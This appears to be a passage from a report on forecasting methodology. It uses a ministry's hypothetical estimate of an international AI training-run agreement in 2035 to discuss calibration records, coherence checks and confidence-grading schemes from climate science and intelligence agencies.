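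Unresolved questions add a bias that a larger sample does not remove. Suppose an expert gives 20% to each of 50 events happening *by* the end of 2035, and three of them have happened by 2028. The other 47 questions are still open because they can't resolve as no before the deadline. A table of the resolved questions would show that every event she gave 20% had happened. The analyst should include only questions whose deadlines have passed, however early some of them resolved. The ministry's own question can't cause this bias because it concerns the situation *on* a single date, but it will add nothing to anyone's table until 2036.

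### The record in politics, from months to 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started the best-known research on experts' political forecasts. In his Expert Political Judgment project, specialists gave probabilities for events one, three or five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the results. Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields, even on questions in their own field. On changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, they had trouble beating a simple rule that extrapolated from base rates. Accuracy fell for more distant events. The project did not find that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often claim it did.

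The Good Judgment tournaments gave more encouraging results over shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This finding concerns discrimination rather than calibration, and 300 days is less than a tenth of the time remaining until the end of 2035.

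For longer periods, researchers have little to score. The funder Open Philanthropy looked into old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge, and that even precise ones can be impossible to check if the necessary information is secret or no longer collected. After a talk at the Long Now Foundation, for example, Tetlock gave a 70% chance that in ten years US national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. Outsiders can't check this forecast because most of those estimates are classified.

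Tetlock and his colleagues did have one set of long-range forecasts that they could score. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked small groups how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last questions closed in 2022. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

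| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate for every case | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

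The researchers calculated the base-rate forecasts from what actually happened, which gave those forecasts an unfair advantage, but people still beat them at 10 and 25 years on both subjects. The nuclear specialists did best. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country went nuclear and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. The specialists also had a lower rate of false alarms. Across all three periods, 15 of their 66 forecasts above 50% proved wrong, compared with 37 of the other forecasters' 83.

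Specialist knowledge gave no advantage on questions about borders. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for an informed outsider to miss key facts, while a border dispute is not. The agreement on training runs would probably fall between the two. Someone who knows how to inspect a data centre may well see things about verification that a general forecaster misses, but that knowledge is much less useful for predicting whether Washington and Beijing will want an agreement.

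The 25-year nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. They account for five positive outcomes among 42 questions, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997. The four nuclear specialists in the 1988 group and the 11 in the 1997 group spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues describe the result as a product of easy questions in a placid period of history. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and a first agreement to limit a new technology isn't such a subject.

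The same study shows why a good score on a catastrophe question can be hard to interpret. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and 11% within 25 years. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used in the first ten years, their average score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Nobody can know whether the specialists judged the danger well or the world was lucky.

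Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for such questions, which is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. When the event happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 4.6 and one who said 0.1% scores 6.9, while their Brier scores are almost the same. This gives forecasters a stronger reason to avoid understating a catastrophic risk, but it provides no more information when the catastrophe doesn't happen.

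### The record on AI

LEAP, an expert panel, should eventually provide a better record for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) had recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy when LEAP launched in November 2025, and planned to survey them about once a month for three years. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public (58 and 1,022 respondents, respectively, in the second survey), which allows comparisons between groups. But many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040, so it is too early for a full calibration table.

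The most recent attempt to score the panel's forecasts, among others, comes from one of its members. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results up to October 2026:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
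| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

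Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and scored most of them before their deadlines, which biases the result towards underestimates. The best score on a test can only rise, so it can pass a forecast for the end of 2026 at any time, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd says his revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. This bias does not account for the large misses, such as FrontierMath, where scores had reached nearly three times Todd's forecast with three months to go and no later result can bring the best score back down.

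The question about the length of software tasks shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR's published figure was already 3 hours 6 minutes. For the forecast to prove right, the record would have had to rise by less than 20 minutes in the almost eight months left. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track.

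Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

Forecasts for the end of 2025 allow a fairer test because that year is over. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% when the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was too low, at 60% when the result was 72.6%, and the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters underestimated some kinds of progress but not all, and a rule such as "double every forecast"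 would have made the FrontierMath forecast much worse.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute's current count; Hadshar gave the two numbers in reverse. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters especially. For example, AI systems achieved a gold medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, though superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

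That result favours the experts by a factor of nearly four, but only on one question. The tournament's forecasts of catastrophe will be far less informative. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.35%. These estimates differ by a factor of 35, but they imply similar probabilities of no catastrophe, 99.99% and 99.65%. Four more years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about which group was closer.

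Older surveys did not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that their forecasts, taken together, had got the pace "just right". Armstrong and Sotala had earlier collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Too few of these predictions included probabilities to build a calibration table.

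### Errors about AI and errors about governments

None of these scored collections is about AI laws or treaties. The Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2026 asked whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, but that is one question over a few months. LEAP's question about governments restricting the release of an AI system runs to 2030. Too few forecasts about AI treaties have resolved to assess calibration. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts of human-level AI, for which there is far more data.

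Forecasters' record on AI capabilities may not show how well calibrated they are on governance. Even if they have expected AI to advance too slowly, they may not be making the same mistake about the laws that will follow. Faster progress could frighten governments into negotiating, but it could also make them unwilling to give up a lead and leave too little time to design inspections.

Suppose the ministry's expert gives 30% to very fast progress in AI and then learns that she should have said 60%. What this does to her forecast of the agreement depends on her other beliefs:

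| What she believes about fast progress | Agreement if progress is fast | Agreement if it is slower | Forecast at 30% | Forecast at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It frightens governments into talks | 22% | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| It sets off a race | 8% | 18% | 15% | 12% |

Both versions of the expert start at 15% and have made the same mistake about AI, but they should correct it in opposite directions.

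Forecasters have often erred in different directions on different subjects. In the long-range study, they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about two percentage points on average and underestimated changes to borders by about two. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament on AI, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The ministry therefore has no good reason to raise or lower the panel's 11% just because its members underestimated progress on mathematics tests. It could instead ask them for the probability of the agreement under fast and under slower progress, and update the weight given to each scenario as news about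 AI arrives.

### Milestones before 2035

Since the ministry can't wait for its main question to resolve, it can ask about earlier events on the way to the agreement. Suppose the expert gives a 25% chance that the United States and China will open formal talks on limiting training runs by the end of 2028. She thinks the agreement 36% likely if they do and 8% likely if they don't, which gives

0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 8% = 15%

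At the end of 2028, the ministry can score her 25% forecast. One result proves little, but with several milestones and several panellists the ministry can begin a calibration table, provided it allows for the correlation between them. It can also check whether she revises her long-range forecast as she said she would. If there are no talks and she still says 15% instead of 8%, she should be able to name other good news that offset their absence. If she can't, her conditional forecasts of 36% and 8% did not reflect how she thinks.

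Milestones mostly test beliefs about the early steps. Whether talks open by 2028 is evidence about her 60% chance that governments never negotiate an agreement, but not about her 20% chance of a withdrawal after ratification. It is also unclear how well success on early questions predicts success on late ones. In Tetlock's study, the nuclear specialists who led after five years still led after 25. The researchers suggest that forecasters with an early advantage may also lose accuracy more slowly, but they found an early advantage on only one of their two subjects.

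### Scoring forecasters against one another

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used another substitute, reciprocal scoring. For questions beyond 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. The organisers scored these predictions by how close they were, so they could pay rewards without waiting for the questions to resolve. To score well, participants had to understand the arguments of people who disagreed with them.

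Hadshar reports that people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among the AI experts, but 3% among those in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring. This is not good evidence that the lower figure is more accurate. The top group included only five AI experts. Superforecasters also earned their better scores by predicting one another. They predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Reciprocal scores seem to correlate with accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether they do over decades.

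Reciprocal scoring can expose a forecaster who has misunderstood the question or doesn't know that her view is unusual, but not a mistake that everyone shares. A forecaster who in 2025 expected a score of 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, and assumed that others would agree, would have received a poor reciprocal score even though her forecast was right.

The comparison also depends on other people being able to say what they think. LEAP asked its panel to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and *A major flaw* objects that panellists could not answer "none of these". If some of them picked the scenario they thought least wrong, anyone forecasting the panel's answers is partly forecasting how people respond when the answer they want is missing.

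### Coherence and consistency over time

The ministry can check some answers against each other today. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that a nuclear weapon will be used in combat in the next five years. If she thinks the risk stays constant, she should give 1 − 0.9² = 19% for ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% for 25 years. In the long-range study, most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later answers by less than this. The nuclear specialists came closest to the figures implied by constant risk and were also the most accurate, which suggests that this kind of coherence is worth testing.

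Departing from the formula isn't always a mistake, because she may expect the risk to fall. The only strict requirement is that the chance of an event happening *by* a date can't go down as the date moves later, and forecasts that meet it can still be badly wrong. The requirement doesn't apply to the ministry's question, because an agreement in force in 2035 may have collapsed by 2040.

Asking the same people again each year allows a different check. A coherent expert can't expect her estimate to rise, because if she did, she should raise it now. Her revisions across many questions should therefore go up about as much as they go down. A steady drift in one direction suggests that she reacts too little to new information. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Different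 people answered each survey, and a single jump may have been a fair response to a surprising year. But if the date kept moving earlier, respondents should have started to expect this and adjusted their forecasts.

The size of the revisions can also reveal an expert who reacts too much. Her uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is sure. For a coherent forecaster, the squares of the changes in her estimate add up, on average, to the amount by which this uncertainty has fallen. Suppose she answers 15%, 25%, 10%, 30% and 12% in successive years:

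squared changes: 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.18² = 0.105

fall in uncertainty: 0.15 × 0.85 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.022

Her forecast has moved almost five times as much as her final answer justifies. On a single question, this could happen by chance if real news pushed her forecast in opposite directions and cancelled out. If it happens on twenty or thirty unrelated questions, she is probably overreacting to news, or giving a slightly different number each time because she has forgotten the last one.

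Written reasons help to tell these explanations apart. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. It lists their reasons, including METR's revised measurements and results for newly tested models. A reader can judge whether that evidence justified the revisions and can check the new estimates against METR's next results within months. If the ministry's expert moves from 15% to 25% and writes down only that she feels more hopeful, a reader has nothing to check until 2036.

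## Assigning a confidence grade

Nobody can check the ministry's 11% against the outcome until early 2036, so officials who use it before then will want to know how well founded it is. The ministry could add a grade such as "low confidence", but it would first have to decide what the grade describes. Climate scientists and intelligence agencies already publish such grades, but they define confidence differently.

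### Three official schemes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, keeps confidence and probability on separate scales. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Authors then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". There is no set formula, but better evidence and closer agreement should generally lead to higher confidence. For probabilities, authors use seven terms, such as "likely" for 66% to 100% and "very unlikely" for 0% to 10%.

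Authors usually report either a confidence level or a probability. They should normally give a probability only if their confidence is high or very high, and they needn't then state the confidence level. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings instead of a confidence level. In every case they add a "traceable account", a written explanation of the evidence and agreement behind the finding.

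The agreement on training runs has few precedents, and the panel's five answers range from 2% to 50%. Under a strict reading of the IPCC's rules, the ministry would publish "limited evidence, low agreement" and omit the 11% estimate. That caution suits a review of scientific findings, but a ministry still needs a number to decide how many diplomats to assign to the talks.

US intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The directive, also known as ICD 203, sets seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts may state both a likelihood and a confidence level, but never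 in the same sentence. An official who reads "we have low confidence that the agreement will be in force" can't tell whether the analysts mean a probability of 11% or a poorly supported estimate of 60%.

The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a critique based on information up to April 2019, found that most agencies had adopted these three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried to separate probability from confidence more clearly, using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but it dropped the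 experiment.

British analysts have clearer criteria. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a "Probability Yardstick" with seven ranges, along with a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence. The confidence rating depends on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. It can also indicate how easily the judgement could change. A short statement accompanying the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it.

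The ministry's panel would do well on rigour under the British criteria, because the experts answered privately, discussed their reasons and answered again. It would do badly on information and volatility. The guidance does not explain how to weigh a careful process against limited evidence, so two analysts could reasonably give the forecast different ratings. An official would learn more from the accompanying statement than from either rating.

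| | IPCC (2010 guidance) | US directive | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels | Five, from very low to very high | Usually three, which the directive does not define | High, moderate, low |
| What the grade describes | Evidence and agreement | Logic, sources and understanding of the topic | Information, rigour, and the subject's complexity and volatility |
| May analysts join it to a probability? | Usually they give one or the other; a probability normally implies high confidence | Yes, but in separate sentences | Yes; the rating supplements the probability |
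| Term for 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Term for 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |

### How readers interpret the words

Climate reports and intelligence assessments use different terms for 40%, which would confuse anyone who reads both. Readers also misjudge the terms within a single scheme. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages of almost 11,000 people, who read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One sentence called it "very likely" that heatwaves and heavy rain would become more frequent. The IPCC meant more than 90%, but most readers took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

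The researchers gave some readers the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms in a separate table and showed others the numbers beside the terms in every sentence. Putting the numbers in the sentence helped a good deal, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of answers that matched the IPCC's meaning.

Budescu thinks the definitions are partly to blame, because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than in ordinary usage. He and his colleagues based new ranges on how Americans in the survey used the terms, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But wider ranges will include more answers, and even with the new ones, most readers misunderstood the intended meaning.

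Defining probability terms cannot fully remove ambiguity, because people use the same word for different probabilities. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research in which one person might consistently use "likely" for anything above 50% and another only for 75% or more. Interpretation also depends on context, including how common the reader thinks the event is. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. An official might therefore read "unlikely" as one probability in a forecast about a treaty and another in a forecast about a catastrophe.

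Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the US directive's terms on 924 people. They presented the numerical definitions in four ways, because readers often ignore definitions printed elsewhere in a report. A defender of the directive could dismiss the results because the scoring was strict, but *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analyses the same answers with a more lenient measure and still concludes that the terms did not produce the shared understanding that such important messages need. The ministry can avoid most of these problems by giving a number, such as "11%".

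Confidence labels have no numerical equivalents, and researchers have tested them less. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment, 223 national security officials read plain descriptions of the basis for a probability and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether decision-makers should gather more information before acting. When analysts said that further investigation could substantially change their assessment, the average rating was 5.3 if the analysts disagreed and 5.2 if they agreed. When the analysts expected no substantial change, it was 5.0 if they disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed, so disagreement made officials more hesitant to act even when they would have learned little by waiting.

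The same researchers asked 1,000 people online to forecast political events and to rate three parts of their confidence separately (evidence, room for disagreement and openness to changing their minds). Respondents gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. On Hillary Clinton's chances of winning the 2016 election, they rated the evidence as unusually good and their openness to changing their minds as unusually low, but they also saw unusually wide room for disagreement. Some of this variation must come from careless clicking, but much of it followed a consistent pattern across questions, which a single grade of "moderate" would have concealed.

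### Whether higher grades go with greater accuracy

There is little evidence that judgements with higher grades are more accurate. The National Intelligence University concluded that about 15 years of revised guidance had not shown that confidence levels give accurate insight into uncertainty. In the best-known error, US agencies expressed "high confidence" in 2002 that Iraq was still running programmes for weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and was enlarging some of them. One error can't show how high-confidence judgements perform in general, and Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that nobody had established what the label meant. The agencies could have thought the claim 90% likely, or 60% likely with most analysts in agreement.

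"Communicating Uncertainty," in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that decision-makers can interpret an expert's confidence only if someone has compared her earlier statements of confidence with what happened. But outcomes alone may not show whether a confidence grade is useful. Suppose the ministry collects 200 resolved forecasts of 15%, half with a low grade and half with a high one. If the forecasters were well calibrated at both grades, about 15 events would happen in each group, and the groups' average Brier scores would be about the same. The grades could still be useful if the low-grade forecasts had changed more in the year after publication. If instead 30 of the low-grade events had happened but only 16 of the high-grade ones, the low grades would have correctly indicated poor calibration.

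A ministry that records its grades can run both tests on short-range questions within a few years. Until then, it should treat a grade as a summary of reasons, with no proven link to accuracy.

### Grades in assessments of AI

Forecasters of AI governance have occasionally graded their own work. Metaculus ran a two-day workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, and the organisers asked readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". Resilience is how well an estimate holds up as new evidence arrives. Around 20 people took part, but an average of only five or six answered each question, and the organisers published the medians.

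The warning was justified. In one comparison, on hardware policies and whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, the two medians were 51% and 68%. There were so few answers that one participant changing her mind could have moved either median by many points. However, the organisers gave the same warning for every forecast, so a reader could not tell which forecasts were closer to "low" and which to "moderate", or what news would change them.

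The major scientific reviews of AI try to establish trust mainly through the breadth of their authorship. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel whose members came from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. A large and varied group makes it harder for one school of thought to dominate. But readers cannot judge from the size of the group how strong the evidence is for a particular finding, because experts can agree that a risk exists while having almost no data on how large it is.

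The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) conveys the strength of its evidence through ordinary phrases rather than confidence grades. For example, "one study" found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific papers by roughly 60% in some settings. The panel's 40 members affirm "broad" agreement with the report as a whole, and none of them has to endorse every point.

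Such phrases work reasonably well for results that a reader can look up, but badly for forecasts. The same summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is compatible with a probability of 1% or 60%. The UK government tells its analysts to avoid using "might" in this way, because it implies a judgement without making clear what it is. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. That report would be easier to use if the panel gave separate ratings for evidence and agreement on each main finding, even without probabilities.

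### Grading the forecast in four parts

None of the official schemes quite fits a forecast built from failure nodes. The ministry can borrow the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement, then add the experts' calibration record and the gap between the derived and direct probabilities. It needs to fix the criteria before it sees any answers, for example:

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
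| **Evidence** | Few similar cases, or heavy reliance on assumptions | Several similar cases with important differences | Many similar cases or direct measurements, from independent sources |
| **Agreement** | Highest and lowest odds differ by more than a factor of 10 | By a factor of 3 to 10 | By less than a factor of 3 |
| **Calibration record** | None on related questions, or a poor one | Good on related questions over shorter periods | Good on many similar questions over similar periods |
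| **Derived and direct probabilities** | Odds differ by more than a factor of 2 | By a factor of 1.25 to 2 | By less than a factor of 1.25 |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but they make it harder to choose a grade to suit the conclusion. They use odds because percentage points are misleading near zero. Forecasts of 1% and 5% differ fivefold on how often the event happens, while forecasts of 50% and 54% would lead to almost the same decisions.

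The evidence grade is low because the nearest precedents are arms control treaties, none of which covered AI training. Counting sources would be the wrong way to raise it. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that one decisive source can be enough for a sound judgement. For example, the panel would learn more from a draft agreement already accepted by both governments than from fifty articles about the mood in Washington.

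**Agreement.** Odds of 1 to 49 (2%) and 1 to 1 (50%) differ by a factor of 49, so this grade is also low. Close agreement would have deserved some suspicion because, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and people anchor on earlier versions of an estimate. They suggest that everyone write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion. The ministry's experts can likewise grade the evidence privately before they discuss it, without seeing last year's grade.

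The confidence grade is low because one panel member's past forecasts were overconfident and the others have no record on AI treaties. Training might raise the grade for shorter-range questions. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' assessments, but nobody knows whether this helps with forecasts nine years ahead.

**Derived and direct probabilities.** Suppose each expert also works through the four failure nodes, and their derived probabilities are 1%, 6%, 8%, 15% and 24%. Pooling these by the geometric mean of odds gives 7%, compared with 11% for their direct answers. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.6, which corresponds to a moderate grade. Much of the gap comes from the expert who said 50% directly but whose derived probability is 24%. Replacing his 50% with 24% would lower the pooled direct figure to 9%. The facilitator should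 ask him about the discrepancy before anyone assigns a grade.

The ministry should give a high grade here only if the experts answered the two versions on different days, because otherwise they could have made their numbers match.

The simplest rule for an overall grade is to take the lowest of the four, which here gives "low". Almost every forecast about AI treaties in 2035 would also get "low", so the overall grade will rarely help an official choose between two forecasts. The rule does prevent one strong part, such as close agreement, from hiding the lack of evidence. To compare forecasts, an official should look at the four separate grades and at how far each estimate might move.

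### Stating how far the estimate might move

To make resilience useful, the panel names a piece of evidence, a date, the probability of seeing that evidence, and the estimate the panel would give if the evidence appeared and if it did not. Under ODNI's directive, analysts should similarly identify indicators that would alter their uncertainty. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) also covers opportunities to collect information.

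One such piece of evidence is whether the United States and China open formal talks by the end of 2028. Suppose the panel thinks this is 25% likely, and would raise its estimate from 11% to 26% if talks open and lower it to 6% if they don't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two revised estimates average 11%, which equals the current estimate, as coherence requires. If the panel had said 26% and 10%, the average would be 14%, and it should have published 14% instead of 11%.

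Coherence also limits the probability that forecasters can assign to a large change in their own estimate. A panel whose estimate is 11% today can give at most a 22% chance that it will ever reach 50%. If the panel gave a higher chance, the average of its possible future estimates would exceed 11%, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case. Similarly, someone who is 97% sure of an event can give at most a 6% chance that their estimate will later fall to 50%.

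This limit helps settle a dispute about whether a forecaster can be almost certain with low confidence. The National Intelligence University calls the combination nonsensical, using the example of an invasion that "almost certainly" will happen tomorrow. But Michael Hayden used the combination when he briefed President Bush about the suspected Syrian reactor. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's medical example, a doctor who has run no tests can be nearly sure that a patient doesn't have a rare disease, because hardly anyone has it. "Almost certain, low confidence" makes sense here if the grade describes the evidence about this particular patient, but it makes little sense if the grade describes resilience, since an estimate near 0% or 100% is unlikely to move far.

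How much an estimate might change also depends on what the decision-maker is willing to do. In autumn 2010, President Obama asked intelligence officials to look for other ways of learning who lived in Osama bin Laden's suspected compound. By the following spring they had run out of feasible methods, and he ordered the raid, although the analysts still disagreed. In the Syrian case, analysts were surer of their judgement, but they still had ways to study the reactor and believed it was years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush had time to wait.

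For the agreement on training runs, the ministry might pay for a trial inspection of a data centre. The panel should therefore give two statements about movement, one for news that will arrive anyway and one for news that the ministry would have to buy. The published forecast might read:

> The panel estimates an 11% chance that a verified international agreement limiting the largest AI training runs will be in force on 31 December 2035. The five experts' answers ranged from 2% to 50%, and their calculated probability was 7%. The panel has low confidence in the basis for this estimate because there are few similar treaties, the experts disagree widely, and they have no good record on questions of this kind. If the United States and China open formal talks by the end of 2028, which the panel considers 25% likely, it expects to raise the estimate to about 26%. Otherwise it expects to lower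 the estimate to about 6%. A successful trial inspection in 2027 would raise the estimate by two or three points.

### Grades under inversion

A confidence grade for the probability that a node fails also applies to the probability that it does not. If an expert has low confidence in her 30% chance that key states will fail to ratify, she must also have low confidence in the 70% chance that they will ratify. Both numbers rest on the same evidence, and news that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Readers may still react to them differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest reporting both.

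A confidence grade applies only to the event the expert assessed and to that event not happening. A diplomat who has moderate confidence in a 15% chance of a delay of more than ten years can give the same grade to the 85% chance of a shorter delay or none. That grade doesn't extend to the chance that the agreement will work.

Analysts need to take more care with likelihood words than with grades when restating a chance of failure as a chance of success. On the British yardstick, a 30% chance of failure is "unlikely" and a 42% chance is a "realistic possibility", but the corresponding chances of success, 70% and 58%, are both "likely". An analyst should therefore subtract the number from 100% first, then look up the word for the result.

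A chain of nodes needs its own confidence grade. Suppose the expert has good evidence for her estimates of ratification, verification and withdrawal, but very little for her 40% chance that governments will negotiate. If a reasonable person could put the chance of negotiations anywhere from 10% to 70%, the derived probability runs from 3.6% to 25.5%. If instead only the chance of withdrawal were in doubt, between 10% and 30%, the derived probability would stay between 12.7% and 16.4%. The chain's grade should therefore depend most on the nodes whose uncertainty could change the result most.

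Sometimes the weak point is an unlisted assumption. All four nodes might depend on the largest training runs still needing enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. If developers learned to spread a run over many small sites, governments would have less reason to negotiate and verification would be much harder. If the chance of success is 14.6% when the assumption holds and 3% when it doesn't, an expert who considers the assumption 80% likely should report 12.3%, and one who considers it 50% likely should report 8.8%. If nobody has good evidence about the assumption, the forecast would get a low grade even if all four nodes had high ones.

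The official guidance takes a similar approach. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to grade a conditional finding separately from its condition, and to assess their confidence in any assumption to which a result is particularly sensitive. The UK government says analysts may state where an assumption is the "lynchpin" of a judgement. In the ministry's forecast, the assumption about data centres should appear beside the overall grade, with its own probability.

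Low confidence does not justify automatically moving a probability towards 50%, because such a rule gives contradictory results depending on where the analyst applies it. For the agreement, moving the derived 14.6% halfway to 50% would more than double it, to 32.3%. Moving the chance of getting through each of the four nodes halfway to 50% would instead change 40%, 70%, 65% and 80% to 45%, 60%, 57.5% and 65%, which multiply to 10.1%, almost a third below the original forecast.

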